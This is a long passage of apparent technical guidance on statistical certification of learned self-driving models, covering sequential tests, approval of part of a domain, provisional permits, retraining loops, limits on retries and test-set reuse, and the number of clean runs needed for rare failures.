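With both error rates set at 5%, the acceptance limit is 1/19 and the rejection limit is 19. R starts at 1. A failure is twice as likely at a 1% failure rate as at 0.5%, so it doubles R. A pass is slightly less likely at 1%, so it multiplies R by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995. R reaches the acceptance limit after 585 passes in a row, and each failure takes about 138 more passes to cancel. Five failures within the first 108 scenarios are enough for rejection.

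| Failures so far | Accept once this many scenarios are complete | Reject if the failures came within |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 585 | Not possible |
| 5 | 1,278 | 108 |
| 10 | 1,971 | 801 |
| 15 | 2,664 | 1,494 |
| 20 | 3,357 | 2,187 |

The average length of the test can be calculated from the logarithm of R, which starts at 0 and ends near −2.944 or +2.944. For a model with a 0.5% failure rate, the test ends at the lower value 95% of the time and at the upper value 5% of the time, so the average final value is −2.65. Each scenario changes the logarithm by −0.00155 on average, so the test takes about 1,700 scenarios. For a model with a 1% failure rate, the average change is +0.00194 and the test takes about 1,360 scenarios. These figures use Wald's approximations, which ignore that a failure ending the test usually takes R well past 19. Allowing for this raises the averages to about 1,750 and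 1,480 scenarios.

The fixed test described earlier needs about 3,140 scenarios for the same two rates and errors. Wald's test takes, on average, a little over half as many for the good model and less than half for the bad one. It rejects a really poor model, with a true failure rate of 2%, even sooner, after about 360 scenarios on average. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same errors needs fewer scenarios on average at either of the two chosen rates, as *The Nonparametric Kiefer-Weiss Problem* (2026) notes.

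#### Models between the two rates

That proof does not cover rates between the limits, where the effects of passes and failures on R nearly cancel and R moves up and down with little overall trend. The average test length peaks at about 2,700 scenarios, when the true rate is about 0.7%, but an individual test has no maximum length. A model with a true rate of 0.72% is still undecided after 3,140 scenarios about 30% of the time, after 5,000 about one time in eight, and after 10,000 about one time in 80.

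*The Nonparametric Kiefer-Weiss Problem* (2026) warns that the average length of a sequential test can significantly exceed that of a fixed test when the true failure rate is neither of the two assumed. With 5% error probabilities, the average here is 2,700 scenarios, still fewer than the fixed test's 3,140. With 0.1% error probabilities, a model with a failure rate near 0.7% would need about 14,000 scenarios on average, compared with about 11,000 for the fixed test.

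The Kiefer-Weiss problem is to find a test that needs fewer trials on average in the worst case. One approach, the 2-SPRT, runs two one-sided tests against a failure rate between the good and bad rates. In an example in *Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime* (2026), with rates of 30% and 50% and error probabilities of 5%, a plan of this kind needs at most 45.2 trials on average, compared with 50.8 for Wald's test. *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem* (2021) gives formulas and code for computing such plans for pass/fail results. The saving is about a tenth, but a certifier can get most of the practical benefit by capping Wald's test at, say, 5,000 scenarios and declaring any model that reaches the cap undecided. The cap cannot increase false acceptances, because no model is accepted at the cap.

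#### Using the test in practice

The limit of 1/19 is very slightly too high, because a model with a 1% failure rate passes just over 5% of the time. A model with a 0.5% failure rate is rejected only about 4% of the time. Replacing 1/19 with 1/20 guarantees that the probability of false acceptance stays below 5%, and raises the shortest possible test from 585 scenarios to 595. The guarantee holds even if the certifier checks R only after each batch of 100, which suits simulators that run many scenarios at once.

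The scenarios must come in random order. If the easy ones come first, a model can pass 585 of them before reaching a difficult one. The certifier also has to choose Wald's test before the first run, because switching to it after an undecided fixed test gives the model another chance to pass.

Wald's sequential test rejects a model that fails 19 times within 2,000 scenarios, although the same count is undecided under the limits of 12 and 29. This rejection means that a failure rate of 1% explains the results much better than a rate of 0.5%, but it doesn't establish that the rate is above 1%. A model with a true rate of 0.9% will usually be rejected, which a developer who aims just below the tolerated rate should know before agreeing to the test.

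ISO's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* (2006) contains ready-made plans, indexed by the producer's and consumer's risk points. For automated driving, though, Zhao and colleagues still consider the rules for stopping a test an open question.

### Approving part of the domain

If a model's failures all come from one part of its operational design domain, the certifier could approve the model for the rest. Weng and colleagues consider this harder than checking the domain the manufacturer claims, because someone has to find the safe part. They show that some plausible search methods can fail to find it even with unlimited scenarios.

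A method called QuantiVA searches by splitting a scenario's range of parameters. Its developers applied it to InterFuser, one of the four driving models in the earlier comparison, in simulated situations such as emergency braking and pedestrian crossings. Each had up to 12 parameters, eight of them describing the weather and the position of the sun. A run was unsafe if the car came within 0.2 metres of another road user. The method works like this:

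1. It runs at least 1,000 scenarios and trains a small neural network to predict the closest distance from the parameters.
2. It measures the network's largest prediction error, and uses a statistical theorem to show, with 99.9% confidence, that the error is no larger for at least 99% of the parameter range.
3. A verification program checks whether the predicted distance, minus that error, stays above 0.2 metres everywhere. If it does, the range gets the stronger of two guarantees.
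4. If it doesn't, the method runs another 110 scenarios, of which 80 are drawn at random from the range, 20 lie near the worst predictions and 10 are where the network predicts extreme distances. It then retrains the small network. After six rounds it cuts the range in half along the most influential parameter and starts again on each half.

Each part of the range ends up with one of three labels. Parts where the check succeeded get the stronger guarantee. Parts where the check failed but no run failed get a weaker guarantee that, with 99.9% confidence, at least 99% of the part is safe. The remaining parts contain confirmed failures.

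In one version of the emergency-braking scenario, the whole range of conditions got only the weaker guarantee. Restricting the sun's height to the upper half of its range cut the prediction error from 8.21 to 1.32, and that half got the stronger guarantee. When InterFuser followed a pedestrian, the part of the range that got the stronger guarantee had both a high sun and a low speed. In the scenarios where a car cut in or ran a red light, the method found failures and could not certify the whole range.

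The conditions in which a model drives safely aren't always the ones you would expect. At one pedestrian crossing, InterFuser came too close more often in light fog than in dense fog, and more often with the sun high than low. The developers suggest that it drives more cautiously when it sees less. A certifier who approved it only for clear daylight would have included some of the worst conditions.

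The distance rule also counted some strange driving as safe. InterFuser sometimes stopped in the middle of the road for a red light that was far away or didn't exist. These runs passed because stopping keeps the car away from whatever is in front. The developers noticed the behaviour only because it made the distances hard to predict.

QuantiVA is slow, with scenario runs taking about 390 hours per situation on average, over 99.9% of the total time. It has been tried only in simulation. Its percentages are based on sampling the parameter range evenly, so dense fog may count for far more than it would on the road. A certifier would still need exposure figures to convert these percentages into an invalidation rate.

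#### Choosing the part and testing it on different data

A certifier who picks the part of a test with the best results, then uses those same results to approve it, will approve too often. Suppose the 2,000 scenarios divide evenly into four kinds of weather, with 500 runs each, and the model's true failure rate is 1% in all of them. The acceptance limit for 500 runs is one failure. The model has a 4% chance of passing if the certifier chooses one kind of weather in advance, but a 15% chance of passing in at least one kind if the certifier looks at all four before choosing. Sorting the same runs by road type, traffic and speed as well creates more parts, and so more chances for the model to pass in one of them by luck.

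QuantiVA reuses its earlier samples in each half, so a certifier should treat its map as a proposal about where to test. Its developers also ran a separate 14-day search for failures with a search program, which found none in the situations that had received the stronger guarantee across their whole range. In the pedestrian-following situation, it found six failures in 3,150 runs, all outside the cleared part. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the cleared part was only a quarter of the range, and six failures scattered at random would all fall outside it 18% of the time.

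The cure is cheap enough. The certifier uses the first 2,000 runs to choose the part, then draws 2,000 new scenarios from that part alone and applies the limits of 12 and 29 again. (The exposure figures change with the domain, so the tolerated rate may change too.)

The vehicle must also be able to comply with the restriction. A car can measure its speed and the height of the sun, but it cannot control whether it encounters pedestrians who walk fast. Levy and Perl propose an onboard monitor that detects when conditions leave the certified range and triggers a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop. If the model drives into heavy rain at 110 km/h on a motorway with no hard shoulder, that stop is itself a hazard, and the certifier should include it in the test.

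### A provisional permit with monitoring

The certifier can also allow a small fleet on the road and monitor it. Suppose the 2,000 scenarios are motorway merges, and the model failed 20 of them, each time by merging slightly too close to another vehicle. The upper bound on its failure rate is 1.45%. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 300 hours a year and merging twice an hour, makes 60,000 merges a year. About 600 of these would be too close at the tolerated rate of 1%, and about 870 at 1.45%. The certifier can decide whether the evidence from the fleet justifies up to 270 extra close merges a year.

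The fleet makes 10,000 merges in two months, enough to leave only failure rates from 0.84% to 1.17% undecided. These merges are also better evidence than more simulation if the certifier mainly doubts the simulator.

The same permit could not be justified for severe crashes. The fleet's 30,000 hours of driving a year would give almost no evidence of whether it meets a target of one severe crash in 10 million hours, and the people who would be hurt have not agreed to take part in a test.

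Monitoring can miss failures in a way specific to learned driving models, because a model that merges too close to a car it never detected will not record a close merge. Separate sensors or people reviewing the recordings therefore have to count the close merges. Levy and Perl's monitor would not help, because it checks whether the conditions are within the certified range, and the model can misjudge a merge in ordinary conditions.

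A provisional permit needs an end date and a number of failures at which it lapses, both fixed in advance. Otherwise, a model that never passed stays approved indefinitely.

### Retraining as the default

In its simplest form, the three-way rule sends every model in the band back for retraining. There is a good case for this.

A developer can use the failures to decide what to repair. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, the controller failed about five J-turns in six. The car turned too little in 666 of the 1,152 trials, and in 299 of those it turned less than 30 degrees, so the manoeuvre had hardly begun. It turned too far in another 271. A developer would look for different causes when a car barely turns and when it overshoots. Levy and Perl make the same point about an emergency-braking camera, whose developer could respond to a failed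 certification by retraining for particular angles of glare.

Retraining also preserves most of the work already done on a model that is nearly good enough. A model that fails 1.1% of merges may need a few hundred more examples of one kind of merge, and rejecting it outright would mean treating it the same as a model that fails 10%.

Requiring a change to the model between tests also keeps luck from deciding the verdict. A certifier who retests an unchanged model until a result falls outside the band will accept a model with a 1% failure rate more often than not, as the earlier calculation showed. The requirement at least gives the developer a reason to fix the model before trying again.

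#### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law contains a similar idea. It forbids risks that are too high to accept and requires little attention to very low ones. An operator may run a risk between these levels only after reducing it "as low as reasonably practicable". Courts have taken this to mean reducing the risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Myers and Saigol mention this middle level, but their method does not include finding ways to reduce the risk.

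Under the principle, the developer of a model known to be mediocre, such as the earlier one with 20 failures and policy rates of 0.5% and 2%, has to reduce the failure rate or show that doing so would be grossly expensive. One more round of training will rarely be grossly expensive for a fleet of 100,000 cars, so the principle usually supports retraining. But a developer who has retrained three times with little effect, and can show why, may have a case for approval, whereas an automatic rule would require retraining indefinitely.

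It fits much less well when the result is merely uncertain, because the law requires an operator to reduce a risk that somebody has assessed. If a test of 2,000 scenarios cannot distinguish a failure rate of 0.7% from one of 1.3%, nobody yet knows whether there is a risk to reduce.

#### Why retraining should not be automatic

An undecided result often reflects the number of scenarios tested more than the model's failure rate. After 2,000 scenarios, even a model with a true failure rate of 0.7% is more likely than not to get an undecided result. After 100, a rule that automatically sends back undecided models would send back a model that never fails.

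Rare outcomes make this worse. Myers and Saigol consider a tolerated rate of one fatal crash in 10 million scenarios and a test of 10 million scenarios. By their count, a result of zero, one or two crashes is inconclusive, so even a model with no crashes would have to be retrained. By the exact calculation, three crashes are also inconclusive, because a model at the tolerated rate has three or more about 8% of the time.

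Retraining also discards evidence, because the 2,000 results describe the old version and the certifier cannot add them to the new version's results. The new version may have faults that the old one lacked. Extending the test would have kept every result. In QuantiVA's experiments, a simulated run took a little over two minutes. At that speed, another 2,000 runs would take about 80 hours on one machine, or four hours on 20. Few developers could retrain a driving model, check it and resubmit it in that time.

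The argument for retraining is therefore strongest when the certifier knows the model is mediocre and weakest when the certifier knows very little about it, so a rule that prescribes the same action in both cases will be wrong in one of them.

### A rule that separates the two cases

Before counting failures, the certifier should check for grounds to refuse the model. A single breach of a prescriptive rule is enough. The certifier should also refuse if there are severe failures, even when the total is inside the band, or if the developer can't explain the failures, since retraining without a diagnosis may not fix them. Refusal need not be permanent, but it closes the application, while a retraining order keeps it open.

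If nothing rules the model out, the certifier has to ask whether a longer test would probably accept it. In the running example, suppose the longest test that the certifier can afford is 10,000 scenarios, with an acceptance limit of 83. A model with a true rate of 0.8% would pass that test about 66% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.85% about 44%. So it makes sense to extend up to an observed rate of 0.8%, or 16 failures in 2,000, and to retrain above it:

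| Failures in 2,000 | Response |
|---|---|
| 12 or fewer | Accept |
| 13 to 16 | Run 10,000 new scenarios: accept at 83 failures or fewer, reject at 118 or more, otherwise retrain |
| 17 to 28 | Retrain |
| 29 or more | Reject |

Few models at the tolerated failure rate reach the longer test, so adding it creates little extra risk of error. A model with a true failure rate of 1% is accepted 4.7% of the time overall, and the chance of false rejection also stays below 5%. With the longer test included, a model with a 0.5% rate is accepted about 97% of the time. A model with a 0.7% rate is accepted about 74% of the time, twice as often as after the first test alone.

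A model that ends the longer test with 84 to 117 failures goes back for retraining. That decision is better justified than it would have been after 2,000 scenarios, because the model's failure rate is now known to be close to 1% and further testing would only confirm that. If the failures cluster, the certifier can instead offer a smaller domain, subject to testing on new scenarios from that domain. A provisional permit makes sense mainly when the failures are minor and the doubt is about the simulator.

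With two policy rates, the choice depends on the confidence bounds on the failure rate. If both bounds lie between the policy rates, the developer should retrain the model. If either policy rate lies between the bounds, the certifier should extend the test, provided the budget allows it.

A developer with 15 failures may prefer to retrain the model rather than wait for the longer test. The certifier can allow that, but the 4.7% chance of false acceptance then applies to each version separately, so the overall chance grows with each new version the developer submits.

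## Retraining the model and testing it again

A retraining order sends the developer back to work with a list of failures. The work then goes in this order:

1. Diagnose the failures. Sort them by cause, and find out at which moment in each run the model first went wrong.
2. Change the training. Add examples of the situations the model handles badly, or change the training method if the model already had plenty of them.
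3. Check for new failures. Run the old and new versions on the same scenarios, including ordinary ones that the old version passed.
4. Submit the new version for a test on held-out scenarios, which the developer has neither seen nor used for training or tuning.

The first three steps use the developer's own scenarios, and the developer can repeat them as often as time allows. Only the fourth step counts as an attempt at certification.

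### A retraining loop in practice

Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, retrained three published driving models to handle one hazard, a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked vehicle. Their recordings of real traffic contained no such event, so they rebuilt 140 recorded street scenes as 3D computer models and inserted the vehicle and the pedestrian. Each scenario had a control with the same street and parked vehicle but no pedestrian. Before training, they set aside 20 scenes for development and sealed another 20 until the end.

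To diagnose the failures, they scored each stage of the encounter separately, checking whether the model slowed down as it approached the parked vehicle, braked harder when the pedestrian appeared, stayed stopped and then set off again. They also sorted the failures into four groups by how soon the car would reach the pedestrian, from 1.1 to 2 seconds. Each new round of training included more scenarios from the groups with the highest failure rates. A rule-based driver demonstrated the right response, and the model learned to copy it. Recordings of ordinary driving made up 80% of the training mix, so that the model would not lose what it had already learned.

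Leaving out either precaution lowered the failure rate but made the model drive worse. Without the ordinary driving data, one of the models, ReCogDrive, hit fewer pedestrians, but its error on ordinary recordings rose by 41% instead of 5%. Without the controls, it learned to brake whether or not anyone was there. The share of its planned paths that avoided the pedestrian rose from 75% to 94%, so a developer who looked only at the failure rate would have chosen this version. On an empty street, however, it planned to cover only 22% of the distance that the rule-based driver covered, compared with 67% when the controls were included.

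These are the results on the sealed scenes after five rounds, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Model | Paths avoiding the pedestrian, before | After | Distance covered with no pedestrian, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26.1% (21.4–31.1) | 57.9% (54.3–61.7) | 75%, 91% |
| ReCogDrive | 39.0% (35.8–42.6) | 76.5% (72.4–80.5) | 88%, 73% |
| LAW | 96.7% (93.5–99.3) | 79.1% (76.8–81.1) | 11%, 87% |

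AutoVLA and ReCogDrive improved by far more than chance could explain. LAW's score fell, but the retrained model is more useful. The original version had avoided pedestrians by hardly moving. After retraining, LAW drove almost normally and hit more pedestrians.

Most of the improvement came early. AutoVLA gained only 0.1 percentage points in the fifth round, and ReCogDrive's score fell slightly in the fourth, although that version had done better on the development scenes. Adding the new scenarios helped more than directing them at past failures. In a separate comparison with equal amounts of training, ReCogDrive went from 39% to 69% when the researchers spread the scenarios evenly over the four groups, and to 75% when they directed them at past failures.

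All these scores are "open-loop", meaning that the model plans a path from fixed points along somebody else's drive, so its mistakes never change what it sees next. When Luo and colleagues let AutoVLA drive in simulation, the retrained version hit the pedestrian in 74.9% of runs, up from 35.6% before retraining, even though retraining had doubled its open-loop score. Two further rounds of training, using situations that the model had got itself into, cut the collision rate to 12.3%. A developer should therefore run step 3 with the model in control of the car, as the certifier will.

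A trial with a real van and a pedestrian dummy was more encouraging but very small. ReCogDrive passed safely in one of five runs before retraining and in four of five after the open-loop rounds. Two equally good versions would differ by that much about 20% of the time. The version with additional simulated driving passed safely in only two of five runs.

### Earlier results

Training on failures is older than these models. In *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) worked with Dave-2, a small network that steers a car along a track from camera images. They searched for pairs of starting states that differed slightly in speed, angle or position, where the model stayed on the track from one state and left it from the other. They then had an autopilot drive from the failing states and used its steering as extra training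 data.

They retrained two versions of the model this way and tested them on eight tracks that neither had seen. The average success rate rose from 8.8% to 32.8% for one and from 18.8% to 32.5% for the other, with no loss on the original track. Several tracks remained impossible for both.

An average success rate over all the tracks can hide a near-total loss of ability on one of them. Retraining the second version on states from a rival search method left its average almost unchanged, at 19.5%. But its success rate fell from 56% to 0.1% on one track and from 70% to 57% on another, while it rose from zero to 41% on a third.

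*DeFIX* (Dagdanov, Eksen and colleagues, 2022) turned the places where a driving model had failed into short training scenarios and trained a separate driving program on one of them. Another network controlled when the system switched to that program. The paper reported 15% better route completion than the closest competing method. However, training and evaluation used the same simulated town, so the result does not show how much of the improvement would carry over to streets where the model had not already failed.

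### Comparing the old version with the new one

In step 3, the developer has to determine whether a change in the failure rate is due to a better model or to chance. The fairest way is to run both versions on the same scenarios, none of them used for training, so that neither version gets an easier set. Suppose the old version fails 20 of 2,000 development scenarios. The new version passes 15 of those 20 but fails 9 that the old one passed, for a total of 14 failures. The failure rate has fallen from 1% to 0.7%, which suggests an improvement.

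These results are only weak evidence that the retrained version is better. Both versions passed 1,971 scenarios and both failed five, so those scenarios don't help to decide between them. In the other 24, retraining fixed 15 failures and caused nine new ones. If the versions were equally good, each of the 24 would be equally likely to favour either one, and the chance of nine or fewer favouring the original would be 15.4%. Doubling this to allow for a difference in either direction gives a two-sided p-value of 0.31 (the exact McNemar test), so two equally good versions would split at least this unevenly nearly one time in three. With 15 failures fixed, the p-value would have been below 0.05 only if retraining had caused at most five new ones.

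A developer who reran only the 20 old failures would see 15 successes and miss the nine new failures. In a simulator whose results vary between repeats, some of the 15 might have passed without retraining.

The developer should look at each of the nine whatever the p-value, since one new collision can outweigh 15 mended short following distances.

#### Checks fixed in advance

*A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* is a good model for such comparisons. The researchers shrank a trained network in stages to run on a cheaper computer, and tested each version on five simulated tasks, from plain lane-following to stopping at a sign while pedestrians crossed. They set their pass criteria before they had any results and never relaxed them. For each measure, such as collisions or stop-line violations, a version had to meet an absolute requirement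 and also stay within a fixed margin of the original network's result on the same runs. The second condition catches versions that meet the absolute requirement but perform notably worse than the original.

Removing about 92% of the network's weights made it fail all five tasks. The researchers then trained the small network to copy the original. When the examples came only from the hardest task, it completed every run of the two stop-sign tasks and none of the three simpler ones. With examples from all five tasks, it passed all five. A developer who retrains a model only on the scenarios it failed similarly risks making it fail simpler ones.

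The study ran each version only eight times per task, which is enough to show that a version has lost an ability but too few to measure its failure rate. A version that fails one run in ten passes all eight 43% of the time. Eight passes are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 31%.

The run counts alone are weak evidence even for the study's most striking result. The small network completed all eight runs of a stop-sign task, but only three of eight after the researchers converted its numbers to 8-bit integers. Five differences, all in one direction, give a p-value of 0.06. The fault is still convincing because the car stopped at the line and never set off again, and the network gave exactly the same zero-speed commands whenever the researchers repeated the run.

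### How repeated attempts weaken the test

Suppose the retraining has no effect, so the model's true failure rate stays at exactly 1%. The certifier tests each new version on 2,000 fresh scenarios with the limits of 12 and 29. Each attempt ends in acceptance with probability a = 3.83%, in an undecided result with probability u = 92.81%, and in rejection with probability 3.36%.

If each undecided result allows another attempt, the model can pass on the first with probability a, on the second with probability ua, on the third with probability u²a, and so on. Adding these up gives:

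a + ua + u²a + … = a / (1 − u) = 0.0383 / 0.0719 = 0.53

The model therefore passes in the end about 53% of the time, just as an unchanged model does when the certifier keeps retesting it. Reaching a final verdict would take 14 attempts on average, and few developers would go on that long. But the chance of false acceptance passes 5% at the second attempt:

| Attempts | Chance that a 1% model has passed |
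|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 10.7% |
| 5 | 16.6% |
| 10 | 28.0% |

Retries mainly help models whose failure rate is very close to the tolerated rate. A model with a true failure rate of 1.2% eventually passes only about 3% of the time, because it is usually rejected first. This protection depends on rejection being final, since even a poor model will eventually pass if it can return without limit.

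#### Dividing the error allowance

The certifier can cap the number of attempts and divide the 5% among them. The chance that at least one of several versions passes wrongly is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The total therefore stays below 5% whatever the retraining does, even if each version is a completely different model. With 2,000 fresh scenarios per attempt, rejection at 29, and retraining that again has no effect, an equal division gives:

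| Attempts allowed | Accept at or below | 1% model passes in the end | 0.5% model passes first time | 0.5% model passes in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 3.8% | 79% | 79% |
| 2 | 11 | 4.1% | 70% | 91% |
| 3 | 10 | 3.0% | 58% | 93% |
| 5 | 9 | 2.2% | 46% | 95% |

Allowing more attempts makes the first one harder to pass, which penalises developers who submit a good model straight away. An unequal division between attempts avoids this. If the acceptance limit is 12 for the first attempt and 10 for a single retry, a model with a 1% failure rate has a 4.8% chance of passing across both attempts. A model with a 0.5% failure rate still has a 79% chance of passing on the first attempt, and a 91% chance overall. This is probably the best arrangement for a certifier willing to allow one retry.

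The risk of a false rejection also grows with each attempt. With three attempts and a rejection limit of 29, a model with a failure rate just below 1% has an almost 10% chance of being rejected. Raising the limit to 31 brings this below 4%. The rule from the previous section, which sends results of 13 to 16 to a longer test, already uses 4.7% of the allowance on the first version. A certifier who combines that rule with retries therefore has to tighten both stages.

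The certifier should count attempts by applicant and operational design domain. Otherwise a developer could reset the count by renaming the model. A developer who withdraws after seeing partial results should also lose an attempt.

### Reusing the same scenarios

Every attempt so far has used new scenarios. Reusing the old ones creates a different problem. If the developer knows which 20 scenarios the model failed, retraining can correct those 20 failures while barely changing the true failure rate, because the source can produce endless other scenarios. The model could then pass the second test with no failures and still fail 1% of new scenarios.

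Keeping the scenarios secret helps, but the verdicts also give something away. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models*, by Renggli and colleagues, deals with this problem for software teams that test every new version of a model automatically. They calculate how many labelled examples a basic method needs to measure accuracy to within one percentage point with 99.99% reliability:

| Use of the test set | Labelled examples |
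|---|---|
| One model | 46,000 |
| 32 models, with results withheld from the developers | 63,000 |
| 32 models, with each result known before the next model | 156,000 |

The second figure is higher than the first because the allowed error is divided among 32 models. The third allows for developers who change their models in response to earlier results. There are 2³² possible sequences of 32 pass-or-fail results, about 4.3 billion, and the developers might build a different model after each, so the test has to be reliable for all of those models. This is a worst case, and the researchers' own techniques reduce the number of examples by up to a hundredfold for some common tests.

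One of their options resembles certification. The developers learn each result until a model passes, and then the team replaces the test set. Every attempt before the last has failed, so only one sequence of results can lead to each new version. With 32 attempts, the test therefore has to allow for only 32 possible models, and 63,000 examples are enough again.

By the same reasoning, a certifier could reuse one secret set of 2,000 scenarios for three attempts, with an acceptance limit of 10, provided the developer learned only that the result was undecided. If the certifier also announced the number of failures, the acceptance limit would have to drop to 5. With that limit, an undecided result could be any of 23 counts, from 6 to 28 failures. Because the developer could respond to each count with a different version, there would be 1 + 23 + 529 = 553 possible versions over three attempts,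 and the 5% would have to cover all of them. A model with a true rate of 0.5% would then pass its first attempt only about 7% of the time.

No real developer could exploit the counts that well. But the calculation shows how hard it is to guarantee that a reused test stays valid when even a little information about it leaks.

Renggli and colleagues build on two results from 2015 about reusing a held-out set. Dwork and colleagues' method returns the training-data result if it roughly agrees with the held-out result, and otherwise returns the held-out result with random noise added. Blum and Hardt's Ladder, designed for machine-learning competitions, publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin. Both suit a developer's internal scoreboard better than a certificate. At a 1% limit the verdict depends on a few failures, so a certifier can't tolerate much noise.

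### What fresh scenarios cost and who should keep them

Fresh scenarios also let the certifier hand over every failed run after the verdict. The developer needs those runs for step 1. With a secret set, the developer would have to find the same faults independently.

Three attempts use 6,000 scenarios, and each longer test adds 10,000. If the certifier draws scenarios at random from logical ranges, a new set needs little more than computer time. Recorded traffic takes much longer to collect. At two motorway merges an hour, 2,000 merges take 1,000 hours of driving. In the earlier example, a pedestrian steps out between parked cars once in 100 hours, so collecting 2,000 of those events would take 200,000 hours.

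Varying a few recordings is cheaper, but the variants are not independent. Luo and colleagues' sealed set had 200 pedestrian scenarios from only 20 street scenes, so they resampled whole scenes to calculate their intervals. They also split the scenes by original recording, so that no test scene came from a drive used in training. A certifier should do the same, because a scenario that adds a new pedestrian to a street from the training data is only partly new to the model.

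Renggli and colleagues describe two teams. One supplies the test set and decides how reliable the result must be, and the other builds the models. In their strictest mode, the system accepts every new version, whatever its test result, and sends that result to an address the developers cannot read. Once a test set can no longer give results that are reliable enough, the developers receive it for their own use.

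Under type approval, the approval authority or its technical service is the natural choice to keep the test scenarios. It should draw them after the developer has submitted a frozen version of the model, and run them on its own computers, because the developer could record every scene if the simulator ran on its machines. Under US self-certification, the same company has both the model and the test scenarios. It can at least give the scenarios to a team that does not report to the model's developers, or pay an outside laboratory to keep them.

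### When a software update needs a new certificate

A failure count describes only the version that took the test. UN Regulation No. 156, on software updates, already requires manufacturers to assess whether an update affects an approved system. For a learned driving model, a certifier could sort updates like this:

| Change | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Software that cannot affect the driving model, such as the music player | Proof that the model's outputs are identical on recorded inputs |
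| Same network made smaller, or run at lower numerical precision | New test on held-out scenarios, with the model driving |
| Any retraining, even for one kind of failure | New test across the whole domain |
| Different camera, or the same camera in a new position | New test, and a new check of the simulated images |
| Same model in a wider domain | Test of the added conditions, with new exposure figures |

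The compressed-policy study shows why the second row is necessary, even though making a network smaller or less precise is meant to preserve its behaviour. Storing the small network's numbers at half precision broke none of the five tasks, but two methods of converting them to 8-bit integers both broke the stop-sign tasks. One version froze at the line and the other drove through it. Comparing each version's commands with the original network's would not have revealed the danger. By that measure, the version that ran stop lines looked better than the one that froze, and a version that passed every task would have failed the comparison.

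A model that keeps learning on the road keeps changing after it has been tested. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) proposes keeping two sets of weights, one reserved and one that continues to learn. The learning set replaces the reserved one only if it meets the performance standards and the reserved set either fails them or does worse. A person must also approve the change, unless the operator has switched that requirement off. Tests on stored data check whether the system has forgotten earlier skills.

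They tested this method on images of rotated digits, where it coped with gradual changes but not rapid ones, so the results are weak evidence that it would work for driving. The method also checks each new version against the same stored test, which becomes less reliable with use. Each replacement model on a certified vehicle would be a new version, and the manufacturer should submit it before it drives anyone.

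The chance of at least one wrong result from the 2,000-scenario test grows with each update. If a developer releases a new version every month and each has a true failure rate of 0.5%, each version has a 79% chance of passing, but the chance that all 12 pass in a year is only 6%. If each version instead had a true rate of exactly 1%, there would be a 37% chance that at least one passed. A test of 10,000 scenarios solves both problems. The certifier can divide the 5% risk of wrongly passing a model among the year's 12 updates, and a 0.5% model will still pass practically every time. A developer who finds the larger test too slow can combine the changes into two releases a year.

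An urgent repair is harder to schedule because the faulty version stays on the road while the certifier tests its replacement. If the failures arise in conditions the vehicle can detect, such as heavy rain, the certifier can bar the old version from driving in those conditions until the new one passes.

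## Certifying against failures too rare to count

A model exactly at its 1% limit for close merges would produce about 20 failures for the certifier to count in a test of 2,000 merges. The limit for severe crashes at the same merges was 1 in 20 million. Even a model that crashes at a hundred times that rate has a 99% chance of completing the test without a severe crash. The certifier therefore has to work out how much evidence a clean record provides.

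### How many clean runs a limit requires

If a model fails each independent run with probability p, it completes n runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a model exactly at the tolerated rate, the certifier wants that probability to be 5% or less:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is −2.996 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. By the same rule, n runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 3/n. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

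The times below assume 2.4 minutes per run, roughly the speed of the QuantiVA experiments:

| Tolerated rate | Clean runs needed | Time on 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | Under 3 minutes |
| 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 | 1 day |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 50 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 14 years |

A large developer could run simulations for 50 days. But the 30 million runs must be independent and match real traffic, the simulator must be accurate about very rare events, and the developer must repeat the runs after each retraining. A single failure raises the requirement to 47 million runs, and two raise it to 63 million. Even a model with a true rate of 1 in 100 million, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30 million runs.

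Road testing is measured in hours or kilometres instead of runs. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, made a well-known version of this argument in 2016. According to Zhao and colleagues, the pair analysed driving both with and without failures. Kalra and Paddock concluded that the mileage needed was so great that developers would need other methods and regulators would need adaptable rules.

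To be certified against the British rate used earlier, 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ fatal crashes per hour, a vehicle would need about 18 million hours without a fatal crash, which would take 100 cars driving day and night about 20 years. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) cites a figure of 6.62 billion test kilometres to show an improvement on one fatal accident per 662 million km. The rule of three gives only 2 billion km, but the longer distance allows for some fatal accidents. An average vehicle would be expected to have ten in 6.62 billion km, so a vehicle with four or fewer would count as better at the 5% level.

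*Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Concas, Nurminen and colleagues, 2020) describes an older, stricter target, proposed by Koopman, of one catastrophic failure every 1,000 days in a fleet of one million cars, each driving an hour a day. That is one failure in a billion hours, and demonstrating it would take 3 billion hours without a failure.

### Ten million runs without a crash

The earlier example from Myers and Saigol has a limit of one fatal crash in 10 million runs and a test of the same length. A model exactly at the limit averages one crash, with these probabilities:

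| Crashes in 10 million runs | Exactly this many | This many or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 0.019 |

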